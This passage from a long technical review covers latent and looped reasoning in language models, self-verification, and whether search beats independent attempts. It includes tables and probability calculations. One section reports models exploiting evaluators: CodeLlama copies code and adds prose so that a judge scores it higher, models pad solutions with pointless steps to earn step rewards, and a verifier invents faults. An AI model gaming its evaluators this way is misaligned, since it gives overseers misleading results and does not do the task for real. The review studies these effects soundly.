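| Coconut's stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
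| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On ProsQA, a model with no continuous thoughts scored within 1.5 points of Coconut's 97%. Nearly all the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps during training, so Coconut's score is poor evidence for a search in the hidden states. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 10 points over pause tokens, though written reasoning still did better.

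### A proof that one thought can hold many branches

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a search is at least possible. In their problem, a model gets a list of one-way connections between points, a starting point and two candidate destinations, and must find which destination can be reached from the start.

In their construction, each point $v$ has its own list of numbers $u_v$. If $V_c$ is the set of points reachable within $c$ steps, the $c$-th continuous thought is

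$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

a blend of all of them. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The first thought blends A, B and C, and the second blends all five points. If the candidates are E and F, the model compares each with the blend and finds only E.

A two-layer network can do this in $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two connected points. For models with a fixed number of layers that reason in writing, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ tokens for $n$ points, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might be enough. They also trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts, which outperformed a twelve-layer model that wrote out its steps. The two-layer model's thoughts came to blend several branches, even though its training examples showed only the best path. A follow-up, *Emergence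 of Superposition* (2025), studies how training produces such blends.

This is the simplest form of breadth-first search. It spreads to every point it can reach without estimating which are promising, so it would not help with a problem like Countdown, where a solver can reach far too many states to keep. The construction also keeps the points perfectly distinct, which requires at least one number in the hidden state for each point.

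### Whether trained models use this ability

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the Coconut experiment on ProsQA with four pretrained models and then deleted the continuous thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99%. In GPT-2, the final answer was the strongest candidate from the first thought onward. When GPT-2 was instead trained to write out its reasoning, the correct next step was strongest at first, and the final answer became strongest only at the end. The Coconut model had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from thought to thought.

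Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, though some of the drop may occur because deleting the thoughts creates a kind of input absent from its training. The thoughts showed signs of encoding both the correct next step and other possible ones. Making these models wider helped much more than adding layers, as one would expect if each branch needs its own space in the hidden state.

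Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a training-free method that feeds a model an average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the result was almost identical to feeding in the most likely token alone. The averages were close to single tokens, with a mean entropy about that of a mixture of 96% one token and 4% another. Where the model was less certain, the likely candidates were usually prepositions or punctuation marks.

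Pretraining seems to be part of the problem, because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, argues that the trained weights matter more than the latent thoughts. The best evidence that one hidden state can hold several branches therefore comes from very small models trained only on graph puzzles.

### Exploration and exact calculation

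Coconut did better than written reasoning on ProsQA but worse on arithmetic. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) present this as a general law in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, arguing that uncertainty between options helps a model explore and certainty helps it calculate.

Their argument about calculation starts with small errors in a model's internal numbers. When the model writes a token, it rounds those numbers to one definite choice. If an error is too small to change which token is most likely, it disappears. Continuous thoughts have no such rounding, so errors carry over to the next step. If each step adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ numbers and multiplies existing errors by $L$, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

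$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2.$$

With $L = 1.2$, six steps give 18 times the error of a single step. With $L = 0.8$, six steps give 2.6 times the error, and no number of steps gives more than 2.8 times. So the formula predicts serious error growth only for models that amplify errors, and training might prevent that amplification.

The argument about exploration is weaker. Zou and colleagues measure exploration by how close a model comes to giving every valid next step the same probability. They then assume that a model reasoning in writing puts nearly all its probability on one step, which almost directly implies their conclusion that it explores badly. Equal probability is also the wrong target, because a good search should favor the more promising valid steps. The theorem covers a single chain that never backtracks, so it does not apply to a model that writes several candidates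 and backtracks, or to a program that draws many chains.

Their evidence for the claim about exploration is Coconut's 97% score on ProsQA, but a model trained the same way without continuous thoughts scores almost as high. The rounding argument is more convincing, and it gives a good reason to write down exact intermediate results.

### Looking ahead before each token

Noci and colleagues trained models to look ahead in their hidden states. At chosen positions, the model feeds its last hidden state back as input several times, as Coconut does. The first of these states is trained to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. Each state can draw on all the others, so the model's predictions of later tokens can change its prediction of the next one. The model then outputs only the next token.

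| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |
| Extra pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |

Lookahead nearly tripled the score on full-size Sudoku. Pause tokens, which also give the model extra positions to work with, made no difference there. Lookahead's gain on mazes was small.

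Noci and colleagues report that the hidden states blend several possibilities. But the model was trained only on correct continuations. Its training did not include examples of where a wrong number leads or rewards for ruling one out, so any comparison of options would have to develop as a by-product.

### Small networks that revise a whole answer

Some of the most striking results for hidden loops come from networks that solve puzzles rather than write text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two looped parts, one of which updates more often than the other. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from the same year, replaces the two parts with a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly updates a hidden state and its current answer.

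After training on about 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and altered copies of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55% of new ones and the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, they scored about 40% and 45%. Both can change any part of an answer at any time, whereas a language model has to write its answer in order.

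The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, later found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score, so the two-speed design mattered little. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training. The model had also trained on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, so its score does not measure general reasoning ability. It also improves one answer at a time rather than keeping several and choosing among them.

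Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, examined how the hidden states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and a similar puzzle solver converge. Near a solution, the states keep oscillating around a final value. If each loop leaves a fraction $r$ of the oscillation, shrinking it to a fraction $\delta$ of its original size takes about $\log(1/\delta)/(-\log r)$ loops. Reaching 1% takes 44 loops with $r = 0.9$ and only 7 with $r = 0.5$.

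When Park and Rusch removed the swing from a state already close to a solution, the second solver settled on the same answer sooner. Suppressing the swing earlier made that solver less accurate, so some of it was useful. Their title is about when a puzzle solver could stop, and the result does not show that language models stop benefiting from loops.

### What changes from one loop to the next

Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will let a model explore several directions at once. But a loop can also carry a single line of reasoning further, and higher scores could come from either. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports that Saunshi and colleagues proved a looped model can reproduce $m$ steps of a written chain of thought in $m$ loops, given some extra room to work in. A model that did this would be reasoning in its hidden states without comparing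 alternatives.

In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) decoded the scores that Huginn and another looped model, Ouro-1.4B, gave to multiple-choice answers after successive loops. The leading answer was often already the final one while the scores were still changing a lot. Some changes raised or lowered every score together, and others narrowed the gap for an answer that was too far behind to catch up. For example, if A leads B by 2 points and C by 5, a loop that brings B one point closer and C three points closer leaves A in front.

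Large changes in the scores therefore do not indicate that the model is reconsidering its choice. An ordinary language model also gives every answer a score, so the scores alone do not show that a model has worked out where each option leads. The model could still be comparing those outcomes in some other form within the loops, but decoding the answers does not reveal it.

### How much a loop is worth

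Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to compare looping a block with adding new layers. All their main models ran the same number of layers per token, so those with more loops had fewer parameters. They found that looping a block $r$ times is worth as much as making it $r^{0.46}$ times larger. An exponent of 1 would mean that extra loops are as good as new layers, and 0 would mean that they are useless.

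For example, a model with 410 million parameters, about half of them in a block that runs four times, predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million. The block performs as if it were $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ times its size but needs four times the computation, so training the model takes as much computation as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters. The exponent fell to 0.38 when training adjusted the model using only the last few loops, a shortcut Huginn also used, and rose to 0.65 with extra pathways between loops.

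A model that is worse at predicting text can still be better at reasoning, though. Le and colleagues describe a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between a model that ran 12 layers twice and one with 24 separate layers. The looped model was worse at predicting text but averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for the other model.

Extra loops can also make a model worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model, with one to four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the version with one loop scored 43.0% and the version with two scored 64.4%. The score fell to 27.6% with three loops and 22.4% with four.

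Their unusual design, however, runs the loops in parallel by giving each token the previous loop's result for the token before it instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks after the second. The steep fall may therefore not apply to models that run their loops one after another, as Huginn does.

Ordinary loops can also make a model less accurate when they run too many times. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K peaks and then falls, and after eight loops it is 20% below the peak. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced the fall to 8% by varying the number of loops in training and penalizing the model when a loop amplified small changes in its state. Their method also raised the peak by 4%, which suggests that the problem comes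 partly from training.

Looping and written reasoning can work together. When the LoopCoder-v2 team trained their two-loop model to write out its reasoning, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. The team reports that written reasoning did not help the version without a loop on these tasks, which is surprising because it helps other models so much. Rewarding correct answers can also improve the loops themselves. Le and colleagues cite an experiment that used this reward to train every loop of a larger Ouro model. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose to 86.0%, compared with 71.6% when ordinary GRPO trained only the last loop.

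Each loop adds computation to every token, and usually memory, so looping saves time only if it replaces enough written text. The looped language models in these experiments are research models with at most 7 billion parameters. Companies that sell the leading closed models publish few details of their designs, so those models might use loops even if no company has announced it.

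## Can a model tell which of its alternatives is good?

Generating ten options helps only if something rejects the bad ones. Views that rely more on the model alone depend more on its ability to judge those options. An outside search program can sometimes check them with a calculator or software tests. A model that searches in its own chain of thought has to notice when a line of reasoning has failed. A looped model would have to do the same in its hidden states, where nobody can read its judgment.

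Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that language models find it easier to judge a solution than to produce one. Many people expect judging to be easier because checking a finished Sudoku takes far less time than solving one. But if a model mostly retrieves patterns from its training text, they argue, the theoretical difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how well the model will do it.

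### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose a model proposes ten candidates, exactly one of which is correct. A judge passes a correct candidate with probability $a$ and rejects an incorrect one with the same probability. A program then picks at random among the candidates that passed.

If $a$ is 0.9, the right candidate usually passes, but each of the nine wrong ones also has a 10% chance of passing. When $m$ wrong ones pass alongside the right one, the program picks the right one with probability $1/(m+1)$. Averaging over every possible $m$ gives

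$$P = a\sum_{m=0}^{9}\binom{9}{m}(1-a)^m a^{9-m}\,\frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{a\,(1-a^{10})}{10\,(1-a)}.$$

For $a = 0.9$ this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.349) / 1, or about 59%.

| Judge's accuracy | Wrong candidates that pass, on average | Right one picked from 10 | Right one picked from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | 2.7 | 23% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 36% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 59% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 63% |

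With ten candidates (second column), a judge that is right 70% of the time leaves the program wrong more than three times in four. When only one candidate in a hundred is right (last column), even a judge that is right 90% of the time lets through about ten wrong candidates for each right one.

Tree search needs a more accurate judge, because the judge has to keep the right branch at every step. A judge that is right 90% of the time at each step keeps that branch through three steps only 73% of the time. Classical search has guarantees for some imperfect evaluators. For example, Wei and colleagues explain that A* always finds the shortest path if it never overestimates the remaining distance. Nobody can give such a guarantee for a language model's evaluation of its own work.

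The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. When the same model proposes and judges the alternatives, it may overlook an error for the same reason it made the error.

### Self-critique and its early gains

Two methods from 2023 made self-critique popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) prompted one model to write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. For example, the model might first write code that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ with a loop. It then comments that the loop is slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same result, and it uses the formula in the next draft. The process repeats up to four times, with all earlier drafts and comments in the prompt.

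Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The largest gain, from 25.4% to 74.6%, was for GPT-4's replies in conversation. These figures are the shares of direct comparisons won by the first draft and the refined reply, so they show a clear improvement but not a tripling of quality.

In mathematics, scores barely rose. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, so the models could often correct a wrong solution but seldom detected the error themselves.

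*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies self-critique across repeated attempts at a task. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program includes up to three such notes in the next prompt. One task in a simulated household was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The model found a mug but failed to find and use the lamp. It noted that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have started there, and its second attempt succeeded. Using such notes, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks. The program used a simple hand-written rule to detect failed attempts, for instance those in which the model took more than 30 actions.

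For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and revised its program until it passed them. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The difference came from the model's tests. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed them were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, and the method submitted those wrong programs without further revision.

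Shinn and colleagues then tested Reflexion with parts of the method removed, using 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without Reflexion and 68% with it. When it wrote reflections but ran no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs already worked, and it broke some of them. When it ran tests but wrote no reflections, it solved 60%, the same as without Reflexion. Reflection therefore helped only when tests had provided evidence of an error.

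### Self-critique without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that several early studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the model. The model revised its answer only while that answer was wrong, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shinn and colleagues had used this stopping rule on HotPotQA.

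Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the answer key. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K's word problems and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-critique | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
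| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

We should expect some of this decline when a model is already accurate. GPT-4 started with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so it had many more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one. Suppose a judge is right with probability $a$ about every answer, and the model changes whatever the judge rejects. Even if every change to a wrong answer fixes it, the model improves only when $a$ is higher than its original accuracy. GPT-4 on GSM8K would therefore need a judge that is right more than 95.5% of the time.

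The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round with a prompt to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. The GPT-4 tests used 200 questions each, so GPT-4's fall on GSM8K amounts to 13 fewer correct answers.

Huang and colleagues found a different fault in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, in which the model has to write text containing a long list of given words. The feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first-draft prompt did. When they reran the task with the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first-draft prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

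Stechly and colleagues chose tasks where a program could check every answer. In graph coloring, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. Another task was a disguised version of Blocksworld, with the same rules but unfamiliar names. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it found a mistake, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound program judged the solutions instead.

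| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says only right or wrong | Program names the first error | 25 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

GPT-4's errors as a judge explain most of this. In graph coloring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and then went on to worse ones. In the Game of 24, it rejected 21% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. The loop ends at the first acceptance, so if all 15 attempts at a puzzle are wrong, a judge with that 10% error rate will accept one of them about 81% of the time.

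GPT-4 rejected some expressions after working them out correctly. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound checker, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal. Their results for Blocksworld don't fit this well. GPT-4 solved 87% of those problems when it was told the first error in its plan, far more than when it was told only that the plan was wrong, and more than when it was given 25 fresh attempts. Blocksworld is also the one task where GPT-4's own criticism helped. Feedback seems to help when the model knows how to use it, as GPT-4 did with plans for moving ordinary blocks.

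### The accuracy that tree search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good a judge has to be before elaborate search is worthwhile. They had a small model, CodeLlama-13B, write database queries or short Python programs for word problems, and compared three ways of using a judge. The first, re-ranking, is another name for best-of-N. In the second, iterative correction, the model revises its best answer for up to ten rounds. In the third, tree search, the model extends the most promising unfinished answer and completes it in several ways, and the judge scores the results.

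To control the judge's accuracy, they built an artificial judge from the correct answers. It returned the true score $s$ with a set probability and $1 - s$ otherwise. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than both re-ranking and iterative correction. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat them. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect judge to do better than re-ranking.

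Real models fell short of this. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo a correct and an incorrect query, it scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time. Its accuracy on the word problems was 94%. GPT-3.5 was right about 64–72% of the time, and CodeLlama-13B was near chance on the harder set of queries.

In half of a sample of its wrong judgments on the harder set, CodeLlama had favored a query that would not run. Running each query first and showing the judge whether it ran and what it returned helped a great deal, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 90%. Yet tree search still solved 66.0% of the easier database problems, while re-ranking solved 67.0%. None of the differences between the methods with a real judge was statistically significant. On the harder set, re-ranking with this judge took 18 seconds per problem and tree search took 263.

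A judge that is 90% accurate on a fixed set of examples may be less accurate during a search. A search keeps producing new candidates and pursues those the judge rates highly, including those it overrates. When re-ranking succeeded and iterative correction failed on the easier queries, the judge's errors were usually the cause. In 15 of those 37 cases, the loop had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one.

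The 90% threshold comes from one weak generator and two kinds of task, so it may differ elsewhere. Tree of Thoughts did well in the Game of 24 with GPT-4 as its judge, perhaps because repeated ratings averaged out some errors and the program kept five candidates at a time. In *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025), the judge has the simpler job of deciding whether a step needs alternatives at all. Skipping the branching on routine steps cut the running time of three tree-search methods by 75–85% on mathematics problems, often with little loss of accuracy, but the result still depended strongly on how well the model made that decision.

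### Training a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues tested models that had not been trained for self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train the skill directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A Gemini model answers a mathematics problem, reads a standard prompt saying that there might be an error, and answers again. A program checks the answers during training, but the model gets no such help afterward.

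The first attempt, training on examples of successful corrections, mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. The model also learned to correct the mistakes in the examples better than its own mistakes, which changed during training.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Without this stage, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus if the second improves on the first.

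| MATH problems | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right at first, then wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Net change in accuracy | −11.2 points | +4.4 points |

Kumar and colleagues report this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Of those points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to keep its answer. That is useful, but the prompt had caused part of the original loss of right answers by implying there was an error whether or not there was one.

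Models do sometimes correct their own mistakes. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got the correct answer of 3.

### Scoring each step, and how models exploit the scores

A judge of finished answers cannot identify where an unfinished one went wrong. Process reward models score every step; DeepSeek tried them and abandoned them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers obtain the scores used to train these models. People can mark each step, which is expensive. In PRM800K, a well-known collection of such marks, the annotators stopped at the first error. Alternatively, a program can have a model continue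 from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This is cheaper, but a wrong step can get a high score if the model tends to recover from it.

Many step-level evaluators treat a solution as spoiled after its first error. That is a poor fit for reasoning models, which often make a mistake, notice it and continue correctly. Gan and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator to estimate two probabilities for each step $t$. The first, $\alpha_t$, is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the second, $\beta_t$, is the chance that it repairs an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound after the step is

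$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If a doubtful step has $\alpha = 0.6$, the score falls from 1 to 0.4. If the next step looks like a repair, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the score recovers to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.86. An evaluator with no repair term would give 0.38, and a search using it might drop a solution that had just been corrected. The new evaluator beat a widely used one by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search that keeps the best partial solutions, and by 2.1% when supplying rewards for training.

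Better scores do not remove the incentive to exploit them. Chen and colleagues saw such exploitation without any training. When they prompted CodeLlama-13B to fix a Python program, it often copied the program and added an explanation in ordinary words. The result would no longer run, but the judge scored it higher because the explanation repeated words from the problem. Accuracy was 10.2% with iterative correction, compared with 39.7% for re-ranking with the same judge. Rejecting anything that did not run raised the accuracy of iterative correction to 42.2%.

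An evaluator's errors matter more when its scores are used for training, because training makes any text that earns an undeserved score more common, as DeepSeek found while developing R1. If the evaluator scores single steps and the training method adds up those scores, a model can also earn more by writing extra steps that are true but pointless.

### A model that checks its own proofs

Checking final answers doesn't help train a model to write proofs, because the problem often states the result and the reasoning matters more. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

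Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score. But it could still predict a low score correctly while inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, they trained a second evaluator to check whether the reported faults existed. By that evaluator's scoring, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

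They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}},$$

provided the answer followed the required format. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model reports the flaws accurately and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. Honesty about a failure therefore pays, though much less than fixing the proof.

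For the hardest problems, the finished model searched over candidate proofs and judged them itself. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. The program kept the highest-scoring proofs, paired them with assessments that listed faults, and had the model write improved versions. This repeated until a proof passed all 64 assessments, for at most 16 rounds.

Repeated checking can make up for a judge that often misses errors. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, and the checks are independent, 64 checks have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, that proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time, which is why it was so important to stop the verifier from reporting faults that don't exist.

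The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

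This is the strongest evidence here that a model can judge its own alternatives. The result depended on expert grading, two trained evaluators and a field where experts largely agree on what counts as an error. The verifier is not sound in Kambhampati's sense, because it can still approve a wrong proof.

### Self-correction in 2026

Reasoning models now routinely check and revise their work. Gan and colleagues built their evaluator on the premise that these models can detect and repair their earlier mistakes. Yet *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists unreliable self-verification among the recurring failures of language models.

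A model may catch enough of its slips to solve many more problems and still be poor at judging which of its finished answers are right. In 2023, Huang and colleagues prompted a model to reconsider a finished answer with no particular sign that it was wrong, whereas a reasoning model revises as it works, after training that rewarded revisions leading to correct answers. Their general conclusion, that models could not yet correct their own reasoning, no longer holds for mathematics and programming.

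The survey covers papers up to 2025, so it includes little about the newest models. The best recent reason for doubt comes from tasks where no program can check the answer.

### Judgments without a clear test

Choosing a research project is a judgment of this kind, because nobody can check the choice in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge projects as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

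At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Researchers agreed 68% of the time in judgments they made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher making this kind of judgment had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

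The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels in 60% of the pairs. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's result is at the upper edge of what guessing would usually produce.

Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest. Other models gained less consistently, and some of their errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

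The labels are the experts' preferences, and no one has carried out the projects to see which were worthwhile, so a model could in principle disagree with the experts and be right. *TastyBench* instead uses the rate at which papers gather citations, which does not depend on a panel's opinions. Leading models were "quite bad" at predicting this rate, though the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

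An accuracy of 60% is too low to help a search much. Suppose a program ran eight proposals through a knockout, with the judge choosing between two at a time. The best proposal would have to win three rounds, which it would do 22% of the time if the judge were 60% accurate and 46% of the time if the judge were 77% accurate. Picking at random would find it 12.5% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because TASTE contains only pairs with a clear gap in quality, and the good proposals in a real search would often be closer in quality.

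## Does search beat independent attempts at the same cost?

A model that makes more attempts usually solves more problems, whether or not it searches. To find out what search adds, researchers have to compare it with independent attempts that use the same amount of computation. For example, Tree of Thoughts lost most of its lead over chain-of-thought prompting when Yao and colleagues sampled a hundred chains of thought per puzzle instead of one.

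### What counts as the same cost

Researchers usually count tokens, but a token late in a long chain costs more than an early one, because each layer compares every new token with all the tokens before it. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost of writing a chain of $T$ tokens as

$$L\left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is the work per token in one layer that does not depend on the length of the text, and $d$ is how many numbers represent each token. Doubling $T$ doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second.

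For one of their small models, $L$ is 8, $d$ is 512 and $c$ is about 2.2 million. One chain of 4,096 tokens then takes 39% more computation than eight chains of 512. The real difference is larger because the formula omits the step that combines information from earlier tokens, which takes about as much computation as comparing them.

In larger models, the first term, the work that does not depend on length, accounts for most of the total until the text gets very long. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) puts its share at about 88% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing answers of up to 4,096 tokens.

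Two methods that use the same amount of computation can also take different amounts of time. A computer can generate many independent answers at the same time, but it has to generate the parts of a single chain one after another. An agent that acts, reads the result and acts again also has to process its growing record at every turn. *CHART* (2026) compares two versions of a model that looks up documents, one making a single lookup per turn and the other about four. They made nearly the same number of lookups and wrote about the same amount of text, but the single-lookup version processed 2.5 times as many input tokens.

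### Six steps, each right half the time

Suppose a solution takes six steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A full attempt succeeds with probability $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. Three full attempts take 18 steps, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (63/64)^3$, or 4.6%.

Now suppose a perfect checker examines each step as soon as the model writes it, and the model may try each step up to three times. The model gets past a step with probability 7/8 and past all six with probability $(7/8)^6$, or 45%. It writes at most 18 steps, and fewer than eight on average. Independent full attempts would need 228 steps to reach the same probability of success.

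| How the model spends at most 18 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Three full attempts | 4.6% |
| Start over whenever a step is wrong | 10.8% |
| Try each step up to three times | 45% |
| Retry the current step for as long as steps remain | 95% |

Most of the gain from search comes from keeping the steps that were already right, though catching errors early helps a little. The gain therefore depends on how much correct work a fresh start would discard. On a three-step problem with a limit of nine steps in total, full attempts succeed 33% of the time and retrying individual steps succeeds 67% of the time, so the advantage is twofold instead of tenfold. If the model gets each of six steps right 90% of the time, at least one of three full attempts succeeds 90% of the time, so search can add at most 10 percentage points.

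An imperfect checker quickly reduces the advantage. Suppose it judges any step correctly with probability $a$. Half of all steps pass, so the model still finishes a solution 45% of the time. But each accepted step is correct only with probability $a$, so the chance of a correct solution is $(\tfrac{7}{8}a)^6$.

| Checker's accuracy | Finished solutions that are right | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
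| 100% | 100% | 45% |
| 95% | 74% | 33% |
| 90% | 53% | 24% |
| 80% | 26% | 12% |
| 70% | 12% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 2% |

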